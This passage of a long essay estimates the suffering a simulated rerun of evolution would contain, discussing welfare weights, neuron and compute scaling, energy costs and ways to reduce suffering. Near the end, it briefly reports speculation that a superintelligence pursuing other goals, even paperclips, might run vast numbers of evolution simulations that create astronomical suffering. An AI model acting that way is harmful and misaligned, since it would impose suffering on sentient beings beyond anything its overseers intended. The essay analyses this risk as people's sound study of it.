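Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges describe the intensity of feeling at a given moment. They don't account for lifespan, and people live much longer than chickens, so Rethink Priorities rejects the common reading that a chicken's range of 0.332 makes three chickens worth one person. The ranges are also extremely uncertain. The 90 percent interval for shrimp runs from 0 to 1.149, so it includes both no feeling and feelings more intense than ours. Bees score higher than salmon, which the researchers find implausible, but they kept the result because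 they couldn't find a non-arbitrary way to correct it.

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects that the method records most traits as simply present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although bonobos probably have far more complicated social lives. A species can also score badly because few people have studied it. Adding thousands of narrower traits would probably widen the gap between simple and sophisticated animals. Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of these criticisms in his reply. He called the models toy models, said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously, and pointed out that correcting the errors would raise some estimates and lower others. But he thought people should have just as little confidence in the alternatives.

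Fischer does stand by the more modest conclusion, in his *New Open Access Book*, which announced the project's 2024 book, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. This supports the table's weight for fish better than its weights for mites and worms, which are very different from any animal the project studied.

Philosophers also disagree about the assumptions. Tatjana Višak, in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, argues that all sentient animals have an equal capacity for welfare. Setting every weight in the table to 1 raises the total about 70-fold, to 2 × 10^28 weighted years, and nematodes make up 95 percent of it. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), rejects unitarianism, the view that people and animals have the same moral status, so he could accept that a fish and a person feel equal pain and still count the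 fish's pain for less. Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, notes that welfare science has no established method for comparing measurements between individuals, let alone species.

The weight for nematodes is the least certain input. Grilo fitted a curve to the project's later estimates, which gives a nematode with 240 neurons a weight of about 0.025, including the probability of sentience. A few months earlier, Grilo (2025) had used 0.0000067 in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*. The table's figures multiply to 0.0007, between the two. Compared with what arthropods add to the total in the table, nematodes would add a fiftieth as much with the lower weight and about 70 times as much with the higher one.

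### Heads, neurons or computation

Neuron counts can be used to weight the suffering of species that nobody has studied closely. If weight is proportional to neuron count, a person with 86 billion neurons counts 390 times as much as a chicken with 220 million. Adam Shriver examined this idea for Rethink Priorities and found some truth in it, since pain must require at least enough neurons to represent the body and the strength of an injury. Beyond that minimum, he found no reliable connection between the number of neurons and the intensity of feeling. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with thicker brain regions, and others with smaller ones. Intelligence may also make pain easier to bear, because a person can know that it will soon stop. Shriver concluded that neuron counts should be one of several considerations.

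Counting by computation also accounts for some neurons doing more than others. The table below compares the methods using neuron counts from Eukaryote Writes Blog. The computation figures use 33 FLOP/s per nematode neuron (Cotra's figure), 300 per arthropod neuron (a guess), and 10,000 per vertebrate neuron (the human figure).

| Method | Nematodes | Insects and other small arthropods | Vertebrates |
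|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Weights used above | 68% | 32% | 0.02% |
| Neurons | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Computation | 1% | 6% | 93% |

Most of the animals are nematodes, but vertebrates account for most of the computation. The three groups' total neuron counts are within a factor of three of one another, so modest errors could change their order. Grilo gives every fish the 10 million neurons of a zebrafish, which is a very small fish. Using that figure would reduce vertebrates' share of neurons to about 3 percent. His counts for soil animals are no more reliable, since he asked a chatbot how many neurons a typical nematode, mite and springtail have. The estimate for computation assumes that a fish neuron does as much as a human one. If it did only as much as an arthropod neuron, vertebrates would account for about 30 percent of the computation.

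Anyone who measures suffering by computation should count the computation an animal's brain does, not the arithmetic a computer needs to simulate it. Otherwise, replacing very simple neuron models with Hodgkin-Huxley ones would make a simulated hare's pain count 1,200 times as much, even if the hare felt the same.

Grilo uses a formula that includes head counts and neuron counts as special cases. If an animal has *n* neurons, its weight is

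(*n* / 86 billion)^*k*

Every animal counts equally if *k* = 0, and weight is proportional to the number of neurons if *k* = 1. Brobin's best guess is *k* = 0.5, so an animal needs a hundred times as many neurons to have ten times the weight. The curve he fitted to the project's estimates has *k* = 0.188 and accounts for 79 percent of the variation among them. He suspects the fit is so good because animals need more neurons to have more of the abilities the project counted.

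The formula gives the rerun a total of 3 × 10^29 weighted years for *k* = 0, 8 × 10^27 for *k* = 0.188, 2 × 10^25 for *k* = 0.5 and 2 × 10^21 for *k* = 1, a range of eight orders of magnitude. Nematodes contribute more to the total than fish at all four values. Fish contribute more only when *k* is above about 1.1, or 1.3 with Grilo's lower neuron count for fish, which means that an animal's weight must rise faster than in proportion to its number of neurons.

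Someone might instead give no weight to animals with nervous systems below a certain size. In the discussion of *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Grilo considers setting the welfare of every animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp to zero. That excludes nematodes, mites and springtails but keeps ants and termites, and he finds that soil animals would still dominate the total for wild animals today. The same is probably true of a rerun. About 1.5 × 10^17 ants and termites are alive now, and if they had been as numerous for the past 100 million years, they would add about seven times as many weighted years as all the fish in the first table. Vertebrates would make up most of the total only if the rule excluded ants as well.

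### A comparison with farming

For comparison, people killed more than 65 billion land animals for food around 2010, according to Reducing Suffering. Most were chickens that had lived for only a few weeks, so fewer are alive at any one time, about 30 billion today. Farming therefore involves about 3 × 10^10 animal-years of life each year.

At that rate, farming would take 13 trillion years to match the 4 × 10^23 vertebrate animal-years in one rerun. This comparison counts chickens and fish equally and doesn't account for the possibility that farm animals have worse lives. Grilo guesses that the life of a chicken raised for meat is about nine times as bad, relative to its capacity, as the life of a wild fish. Applying his guesses for both animals and the weights for each species reduces the answer to about 700 billion years, or about 50 times the age of the universe.

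A reader who doubts that fish can feel could count only mammals and birds. If 4 × 10^11 of them had been alive at every moment since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, they would have lived more than 2 × 10^19 animal-years, equal to about 800 million years of farming. With Live Science's low number of fish, or with animals weighted by neurons, a rerun would still contain as much animal life as billions of years of farming. These totals equal so many years of farming because a rerun covers hundreds of millions of years and contains more wild vertebrates at any moment than there are animals on farms.

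All these figures assume that simulated vertebrates can feel. If no computer can be conscious, a rerun contains no suffering. No other disputed input could reduce the total to zero. Whether nematodes can feel could change the total a great deal, but not the comparison with farming, which holds for vertebrates alone.

### Running the simulation faster

Shulman and Bostrom imagined a computer that would complete a billion years of evolution in one year. On that computer, a hare that took ten simulated minutes to die would be dead in 0.6 microseconds of real time. It would still go through every stage of a ten-minute death, with the same number of heartbeats and the same sequence of brain states, because everything in its world would have sped up by the same amount.

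On the usual view, a rerun contains the same amount of suffering however fast the computer runs it. A computer a thousand times slower would take a thousand times as long to produce the same total.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this view's assumption that the duration an animal experiences determines how bad its pain is. In *Welfare and felt duration*, he argues that no known account of felt duration makes this plausible. In his summary for general readers, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he points out that simply believing a five-minute pain lasted six minutes doesn't make it worse. For felt duration to matter, it must be something other than such a belief, and he thinks people have only a vague idea of what that is.

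If suffering were counted in clock time rather than simulated time, completing Cotra's 3 × 10^8 simulated years in one year would reduce the total from 3 × 10^26 weighted years to about 10^18. That would still be around a hundred million times as much as farmed land animals live through in a year.

Strangely, this view implies that programmers could make a simulated animal's agony a thousand times less bad by using faster processors, even though nothing in the animal's brain or behaviour would change. Mogensen argues against relying on intuitions about digital copies, and his doubts about felt duration are reasonable, but two runs of the same program contain the same sequence of events, and it is hard to see why the animal should be better off in the faster one.

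### If wild lives are good on balance

The weighted years measure capacity for both good and bad experience, so they don't show whether the lives in a rerun are worth living. Grilo guesses that wild fish and soil animals have an average welfare of −0.25, on a scale where 1 is a fully happy life and 0 is neutral. At that average, the rerun's 3 × 10^26 weighted years have a net value of −8 × 10^25. An average of +0.25 would make it +8 × 10^25.

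The most numerous animals determine whether total welfare is positive or negative. Grilo guesses that wild mammals and birds have good lives, scoring them +1/3, but in his estimate based on the fitted curve, their welfare offsets less than a thousandth of the negative welfare of fish. Fish hardly affect a total that includes soil animals. Whether a rerun would be good or bad on balance may therefore depend on the welfare of animals such as mites and worms, which nobody has measured.

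The rerun would contain suffering even if its animals' welfare were positive on balance. Suppose the average animal enjoys life at 0.3 of its capacity and suffers at 0.2. Its net welfare is +0.1, but the rerun contains 6 × 10^25 weighted years' worth of suffering alongside 9 × 10^25 of enjoyment. Someone who thinks that one animal's pleasure can't make up for another's pain would object to that suffering just as much as if there were no enjoyment.

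*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) warns that a future superintelligence might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets, with most of the animals dying painfully soon after birth. If pleasure still outweighed pain in those simulations, someone who adds up the two would count each attempt as a net good, even one that never produced human-level intelligence.

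## What could be left out, and whether the suffering would go with it

A programmer who wants only to produce intelligence can leave out much of what happened on Earth. Besides the deadly environments and the contests between parasites and immune systems mentioned earlier, Shulman and Bostrom list other ways in which natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. Mutations that are always lethal keep occurring, and selection doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. Populations also get stuck at local optima, which are designs that any small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better.

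Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could fairly easily avoid all this waste and save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they had no good way to estimate whether that meant 5, 10 or 25.

Applying those savings to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure can't be right, because the K computer could do that many operations in one second, and programmers have run far larger evolutionary searches without producing anything like a human mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only if a straightforward rerun would need something like the most detailed neuron model, which would bring the total to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The saving would then leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fifteen times the computation used to train GPT-4.

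Saving computation doesn't always reduce suffering. Many lethal mutations kill an embryo before it has a working nervous system, so a program that screened them out would save computation but prevent little suffering. Giving wounded hares a painless death would prevent suffering but save almost no computation. For each omission, we need to ask both whether the search would still find intelligence and whether the animals would suffer less.

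### Choosing by test

A pigeon fancier can select for showier tails without killing the birds with the plainest ones, simply by not breeding from them. A programmer can do the same by testing every candidate and copying the ones that score best.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved small neural networks this way. In one task, a network had to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Each network practised first, and the program then scored what it had learned. The best networks left offspring, which inherited the connections their parents had started with and none of what the parents had learned. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before practising, but they learned it in 148 passes through the training data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.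 The journal eLife called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. Still, it shows that selection can improve the ability to learn without hunger or predators, since the program simply didn't copy networks that scored badly.

Testing also lets the programmer decide how many candidates to discard. If ability follows a bell curve, the best half of a population is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best one in 500,000, the proportion that survives when a fish lays a million eggs, is 4.8 standard deviations above it. Breeding only from that one gives six times as much improvement per generation, but it takes 250,000 times as many young for each one that breeds. A programmer who bred from the best half and ran six times as many generations could get the same improvement with about 40,000 times fewer young. Natural selection produces less improvement than strict selection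 by testing would from the same number of young, because so many deaths in nature are due to luck.

The calculation assumes that the useful variation already exists or arises often. If progress depends on a mutation that occurs once in a billion births, the search needs about a billion births no matter how many young the programmer discards. Gentler selection would then take many more generations and spare far fewer animals than the calculation suggests.

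Short tests would reduce the amount of simulated life further. Replacing a two-year life with a one-hour test would cut the number of animal-years by a factor of about 17,500. But a test of learning has to last long enough for the candidate to learn something, and a human child takes years to show what it can do. The saving would therefore shrink as the candidates became more intelligent.

Psychologists often keep laboratory rats hungry so that they will work for food. A programmer who motivated simulated rats the same way in a test would bring back some of the suffering that the test was supposed to avoid.

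Programmers may need tests anyway, at least at the beginning, because natural selection can't improve animals that die out before they learn to eat. Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, tried to evolve simulated robots that fed themselves and reproduced. Even with the best combination of brain, body and surroundings, the robots sustained nearly half of their population without outside support.

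### Removing animals painlessly

A programmer who kept predators could still leave out the prey's dying. As soon as a fox caught a hare, the program could delete the hare and credit the fox with a meal. Selection would hardly change, since the hare would have had no more offspring anyway.

It is hard to tell which hares are about to die, because some escape. Running the scene to its end would show which ones die, but it would also simulate the deaths that the programmer wanted to prevent. The program could instead follow a rule, such as deleting any hare whose estimated chance of escape falls below one in a hundred. This would slightly weaken selection for last-moment escapes, but that probably matters little to the evolution of intelligence.

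Removing doomed animals painlessly would help most with those that die soon after they begin to feel anything, since dying makes up much of their experience. It would help a starving deer less, because hunger drives the deer to look for food. The program couldn't remove the deer until the search was hopeless, and by then the deer might have been hungry for weeks. Painless removal also wouldn't help animals that survive their injuries. Some philosophers also think a painless death harms an animal that would otherwise have had a good life.

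### Simulating fewer minds

For most animals, a rerun may only need to calculate how many there are, without simulating each one. A hare needs soil that grows grass, but simulating every worm in that soil, rather than just calculating their number, would make little difference to the hare. The earliest part of a rerun would still need to simulate some worm-like animals, because our ancestors were among them. If equations replaced all the other nematodes and small arthropods, mainly vertebrates would remain, and the capacity for feeling in the rerun would fall from 3 × 10^26 weighted years to about 5 × 10^22, a factor of 6,000.

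Foxes are harder to replace, because hares would evolve to exploit a fox that followed fixed rules. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) suggests how one might build a capable stand-in that is unlikely to feel. The network would be designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to it. This doesn't require knowing which theory is true. The extreme case is a lookup table, which has so little internal activity that only a theory based on behaviour alone could count it as conscious. A table for a fox would be impossibly large, but Hoel proposes altering ordinary networks to make them more like lookup tables. Other options are to break up whatever might unify a network's experience, and to design the network to fail the requirements of today's leading theories.

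Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, mention the simple example of a network without feedback loops, which can't be conscious according to integrated information theory. But the theory already rules out consciousness on an ordinary computer, so removing feedback loops from a simulation run on one would add no protection. It also wouldn't reassure a functionalist if the simulated fox could still learn, remember and weigh risks, and the fox might need to do all three to keep up with intelligent hares.

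One possible answer is to let the stand-ins evolve but not learn. Each fox would follow a few simple rules all its life, and the program would replace unsuccessful foxes with slightly altered copies of successful ones. A clever hare might outwit any one fox, but the fox population would keep changing. It is unknown whether it could change fast enough to challenge animals that learn.

A programmer could also start the rerun later. The table shows how far the amount of animal life might fall, using farming's 3 × 10^10 animal-years per year for comparison. The last two rows use invented populations.

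| What the program simulates | Animal-years | Equivalent time of farming |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal since the first neurons | 3 × 10^29 | 10^19 years |
| Vertebrates, with equations for smaller animals | 4 × 10^23 | 13 trillion years |
| Mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out | 2.6 × 10^19 | 900 million years |
| 100,000 apes at a time for 6 million years | 6 × 10^11 | 20 years |
| 10,000 candidates with human-sized brains, each tested for a year, for 10,000 generations | 10^8 | 1 day |

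The last search would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, the estimate for the human brain. That is between ten and eleven orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure, close to the middle of the three savings that Shulman and Bostrom mention. But nobody knows whether 10,000 generations would be enough, and the programmers would have to begin with a brain design good enough to improve on. Starting further down the table would require them to have already solved more of the original problem.

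The animals in the lower rows are also more likely to be sentient. Almost nobody doubts that apes can suffer, and if functionalism is true, the candidates in the last row might suffer as much as people can. Together they would live as many years as a city of a million people does in a century. They could suffer a great deal in that time, though the total would be tiny compared with the suffering in a full rerun.

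### Whether parasites help the search

Shulman and Bostrom count arms races between parasites and immune systems as waste. But some experiments with evolving programs suggest that parasites can make a search work better.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve sorting networks that could sort any 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Human designers had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

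Hillis's program evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. It scored each network on a sample of test lists and bred from the better half. The best network used 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. The populations had got stuck at local optima, and after a few generations nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from merely good ones.

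Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list the network at its location failed to sort. When a flawed network became common, the tests that exposed its flaw spread, and the network lost its advantage. Populations that faced these tests kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

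This was an early result, and Hillis reports the best network from each method without saying how much the runs varied. He also started all the networks with 32 comparisons copied from the best human designs.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a better-controlled experiment in Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. A program had to perform at least one of nine logical functions to get the resources it needed to reproduce. The hardest function took nearly 20 instructions that had to work together exactly, yet it brought a program no more resources than the easiest. Half of the 100 populations also contained parasites, which could infect any host that performed a function they performed too, and which took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

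The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites couldn't perform. But parasites often came to perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had used earlier, so the hosts had to evolve new and usually harder ones.

The researchers then tested whether parasites that couldn't respond to their hosts would increase host complexity as much. In one version, they took parasites from halfway through the original runs and stopped them from evolving while new hosts evolved against them. In another, they replayed the recorded changes in the parasites, so the parasites changed over time but not in response to the new hosts. In both versions, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to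 them. A programmer who replaced evolving opponents with a difficult but fixed environment might therefore lose some of the added complexity.

But complex functions can also evolve without parasites. Zaman and colleagues cite an earlier Avida experiment that had no parasites and gave larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The difference between that and the 17 with parasites could easily be chance, so graded rewards seem to have worked about as well as parasites. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that a designer could replace natural arms races with a series of gradually harder problems.

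Designing those rewards required knowing which simpler functions lead to the hardest one. Avida's designers knew this because they had chosen the functions, but nobody has a list of the steps from a worm's brain to a human one. Parasites don't require such a list, and they also made the hosts better at evolving. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. We don't know whether graded rewards would have the same effect.

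Programmers can also encourage variety directly. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) also evolves sorting networks, and its method favours unusual candidates as well as successful ones. It explains that a network may have to grow longer, or sort fewer lists correctly, before it can improve. Hillis's first populations got stuck for this reason.

Recent work still uses both conflict and cooperation. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models help evolve programs that fight one another in the computer game Core War. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) examines how programs can evolve to copy themselves and do something useful at the same time.

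In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), an evolutionary search benefited from a limit on the harm that programs did to one another, which is a reason not to assume that harsher simulations work better. The programs needed energy to copy themselves and could steal it. When they interacted mostly within local groups, their populations were less likely to collapse, and more complex programs that didn't steal could evolve and keep performing tasks that the researchers set.

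None of these experiments needed animals that could feel. An infected host in Avida gets less processor time and makes fewer copies of itself, and Hillis's parasites are short lists of ones and zeros. In both cases the search improved because the opponents changed in response to the evolving programs. But these programs evolved to sort lists and perform logical functions. If the aim is to evolve minds, the hosts may eventually be able to suffer, even if the parasites never can.

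### Whether learning needs bad feelings

Even in a world without predators or disease, animals would have to learn what to avoid. The philosopher David Pearce thinks they could do so without suffering. An animal needs feelings that change with its circumstances, but Pearce (2012) argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that those feelings don't have to fall below neutral. A hare might feel wonderful while eating and only mildly content when it smelled a fox, and the difference could be enough to make it run. Pearce calls these differences gradients of bliss. He accepts that constant bliss wouldn't work, because the hare would have no reason to do one thing instead of another. Pearce (2026) still hopes that biotechnology will eventually replace suffering with gradients of bliss throughout the living world.

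Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, can make the idea precise. Suppose a simulated hare receives 5 for eating, 0 for resting and −10 for being bitten. Adding 11 to each reward gives 16, 11 and 1, which are all positive and differ by the same amounts as before.

Programs of this kind usually give later rewards less weight. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, adding *c* to every reward raises the value of every possible course of action by

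*c* + *cγ* + *cγ*² + … = *c*/(1 − *γ*).

Since all the options gain equally, the best one remains the best. This is exactly true only if the hare can't die. If it can, the higher rewards make a long life more valuable, and the hare will take fewer risks, perhaps too few to find a mate. A programmer could correct this by making mating more rewarding.

The behaviour could therefore stay almost the same with no negative numbers. But a positive number in a program needn't correspond to a pleasant feeling. *The pursuit of happiness*, a study based on reinforcement learning, suggests that evolution may have favoured happiness that depends on expectations and comparisons, because this helps animals learn. A hare that expects a reward of 11 and gets 1 is 10 below its expectations, as is a hare that expects 0 and gets −10. If feelings depend on this difference, adding 11 to every reward wouldn't change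 what the hare feels.

The same problem would arise in EcoTwin, which Hahm describes. It simulates wolves, deer and goats, each with a "happiness network" that evolves and supplies the rewards from which the animal learns. A programmer could prevent the network from ever producing a negative number, but that alone wouldn't show whether a deer had stopped suffering.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger takes the opposite view to Pearce. Agarwal and Edelman quote his claim that suffering is necessary for "autonomous self-motivation" and truly intelligent behaviour. In support, they cite evolutionary simulations in which good feelings alone motivated agents less well than a mixture of good feelings after success and bad ones after failure. But Gao and Edelman, who ran those simulations for *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016), also found that agents generally did better when good events raised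 their long-term happiness more than bad events lowered it.

These simulations are weaker evidence for Metzinger's view than they appear. In them, "happiness" is a number that connects an agent's results to its motivation. The simulations show that an agent does better when this number falls after failure as well as rising after success. Pearce would accept that, but the simulations can't show that the lower values must feel bad.

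A better reason for doubt, which Pearce himself mentions, is that mice with extra copies of the gene for a particular brain receptor learn faster but also seem to be more sensitive to pain. Blocking the receptor reduces both pain and learning, so the two share some of their mechanisms in mammals. An engineer might be able to separate them, but there may be no selection pressure for evolution to do so.

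Agarwal and Edelman suggest two ways to keep the benefits of bad feelings without the suffering. Following Metzinger, they treat suffering as a bad feeling that an individual identifies with and can't escape. Many learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that judges the results. They suggest that an animal that saw the judging part as belonging to itself might experience a bad result more as its own assessment than as something inflicted on it. They also propose switching off the animal's sense of self during routine activity and restoring it only for difficulty or danger. They leave open whether either change would work without making the animal less capable.

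Selection might also undo whatever a programmer changed. Pearce thinks that lifelong bliss was no harder for genes to produce than ordinary moods, but that selection removed it because less contented animals left more offspring. If simulated animals started with gentle motivations that could mutate, selection might bring back harsher ones for the same reason. The programmer could prevent the relevant genes from mutating, but a series of fish models shows why this might fail.

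Jarl Giske, Sergey Budaev and colleagues in Norway build models in which simulated fish make decisions through emotions. In a 2013 model, a fish's genes determine how strongly sights and other signals make it hungry or afraid. The stronger emotion takes over, narrows the fish's attention and influences where it swims. Fish that find food and avoid predators leave more offspring, so their ways of responding spread.

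Giske, Eliassen and colleagues (2014), in *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability*, found that they could predict how fish that evolved in a given environment would behave, but not which genes they would have. Different combinations of genes led to the same behaviour. If a programmer protected one set of genes from change, fear might therefore evolve again through another. To prevent this, the programmer would have to look for states that worked like pain or fear, whatever genes produced them, and would still have to work out which of those states felt bad.

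The researchers built fear and hunger into the fish models from the start, so the models don't show that fear has to evolve. There is also little reason to think that these simulated fish suffer. Their fear is a number the program calculates from a few genes and signals, so they are much closer to a simple set of rules than to a simulated brain. Such a model can reproduce some of the effects of fear on behaviour without reproducing whatever makes fear unpleasant. It is much less clear whether the same is possible for an animal that reasons and plans.

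### What different purposes allow

A programmer who only wants intelligence can accept nearly all of these omissions, as long as intelligence still evolves. The animals could never starve, equations could replace the worms, and the parasites could be lists of numbers. The capacity to learn is the one thing the programmer can't leave out, so most of the remaining risk of suffering lies in how the candidates learn.

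The same omissions can spoil the results of a simulation meant to find out what evolution does. A researcher can't measure how often intelligence evolves while rewarding it directly, or find out whether parasites matter by removing them from every run. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* used hosts and parasites in Avida because their relationships there behave much like those in nature. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* used Avida to study the effects of pathogens themselves, so it couldn't have left them out.

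Yet those studies needed no nervous systems. Many of biologists' questions about evolution are about populations, such as which species survive an invasion or how quickly resistance spreads. Biologists can often answer such questions with programs that may die in large numbers but are too simple to have anything like a brain.

It would be harder to leave feeling out of a simulation built to study it. In 2020, Budaev, Giske and colleagues proposed using computer models to study the needs and welfare of real animals, which would require the models to represent more of an animal's inner life. A researcher who wanted to know why pain evolved, or whether most wild animals have bad lives, would have reason to go further and simulate animals that could suffer as real ones do.

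## Who could run it, why, and whether it could be justified

Nobody can faithfully rerun evolution on today's computers. Epoch AI lists xAI's language model Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies seldom publish such figures, so outsiders have to estimate them for the newest models. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is nearly 80 trillion times as much.

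Pooling the world's computers would not provide enough computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s. Fifteen million H100s would need about 200 billion years, or 15 times the age of the universe, to do 10^41 FLOP.

### Energy

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its newest chips can do up to 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Real programs fall short of this maximum, so 10^12 is a fair round figure. This is about ten times the earlier figure for 32-bit numbers, because shorter numbers take less energy to multiply.

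At 10^12 FLOP per joule, Cotra's rerun would take 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second.

| What the computer runs | FLOP | At present world energy use | At the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search with 10,000 human-sized candidates for 10,000 generations | 3 × 10^30 | 2 days | 8 billionths of a second |
| A rerun at Cotra's figure | 10^41 | 170 million years | 4 minutes |
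| The same rerun with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 4 × 10^45 | 7 trillion years | 4 months |
| A million attempts at Cotra's figure | 10^47 | 170 trillion years | 8 years |

These times may be underestimates. Scientists often use 64-bit numbers to simulate physical systems, and by NVIDIA's figures the same chips do about 120 times fewer 64-bit operations per second.

The energy required also makes the earlier extrapolation, in which the largest computations reach 10^41 FLOP in about 2052, doubtful. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued until 2052, chips would do about 6,000 times as much computation per joule as now. The rerun would still take 1.6 × 10^25 joules, four times what the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a year. People could do it on Earth only if computers came close to the physical minimum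 of about 10^-19 joules per FLOP. It would then take as much energy as the world now uses in 17 years.

The search in the table's first row needs about 2,300 times as much computation as the largest models of 2026. Nesov expects the largest training run of 2031 to use 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the biggest data centres planned for 2030 could support up to 3 × 10^29. The search would need at most about 14 times either figure, so a large company might be able to afford it in the 2030s. Its candidates might suffer as much as people can, even though the search would not be a faithful rerun of evolution.

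The most likely candidate to run a faithful rerun is a civilisation that has spread into space. If it collected a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, it could do 10^41 FLOP in a month on chips no better than today's. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that a civilisation that colonised the reachable universe could perform at least 10^85 operations. That would be enough for 10^44 reruns at Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP each, or ten billion atom-by-atom simulations of evolution at 10^75 FLOP each.

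### Why AI companies have little reason to try

People first considered rerunning evolution because it might create artificial intelligence. Companies have since found a method that needs far less computation, which is to train neural networks by gradient descent. It calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the connections together. For a network with a billion connections, this gives a direction of adjustment for every connection, whereas testing the network in an evolutionary search gives only its score.

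The networks also learned from writing that evolved minds produced, but that writing already exists, so a company does not need to start from nothing.

In Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff owns a processor far faster than any other and wants to evolve conscious AI on it. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, a leading AI researcher, who compares AI research to a maze and tells him that speed alone won't get her through it. She would rather build robots that learn language from human volunteers, which Cliff expects to take a thousand years. Real AI did need enormous computing power, as Cliff expected, but it learned from people, as Dehghani proposed.

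*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an argument by a writer named West that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. If West is right, AI companies will avoid reruns for the same reason that they avoid any slow and expensive method. But that reason would no longer apply if a rerun were the easiest way to get something they wanted.

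### What a superintelligence might want to know

Tomasik warns that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might simulate evolution on many planets to learn how various kinds of extraterrestrials are distributed. He adds that scientists might run even more simulations of organisms that could have existed but never did. He expects that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would do science, because knowledge would help it make more of them.

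Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might rerun Earth's history to locate the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilisation visible from across space. If the obstacle is an early step, such as the origin of life, a young civilisation has already passed it. If the early steps are easy, the obstacle probably lies ahead and might destroy that civilisation.

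The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* gives a more practical motive. A future civilisation might want to predict what other civilisations are like so that it can avoid harmful encounters with them. The guide lists detailed simulations of evolution among the possible causes of "incidental" s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Researchers might leave the suffering in because removing it would make the results less accurate or take extra effort.

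One rerun would not meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk, which requires far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. A faithful rerun would contain about as much suffering as Earth has, if simulated animals feel what real ones do. But measuring how often intelligence evolves would take many reruns. Estimating that frequency to within about 10 percent requires roughly 100 reruns in which intelligence evolves. If it evolves in one rerun in a thousand, that means 100,000 reruns.

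Curiosity and entertainment are possible motives too. Tomasik thinks future people might simulate nature because they find it beautiful. Sotala and Gloor consider a future in which an AI gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. If eight billion people divided Bostrom's 10^85 operations equally, each could run about 10^34 reruns, so one person rerunning evolution out of curiosity or for entertainment could create more animal suffering than Earth ever has.

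### Whether these questions need faithful reruns

Much of the search for the Great Filter would involve no animals. Most of the proposed hard steps came before nervous systems, so a researcher could study them by simulating chemistry and microbes. Telescopes could also help, without any simulation. If astronomers found oxygen produced by life on many planets, they would know that photosynthesis evolves easily.

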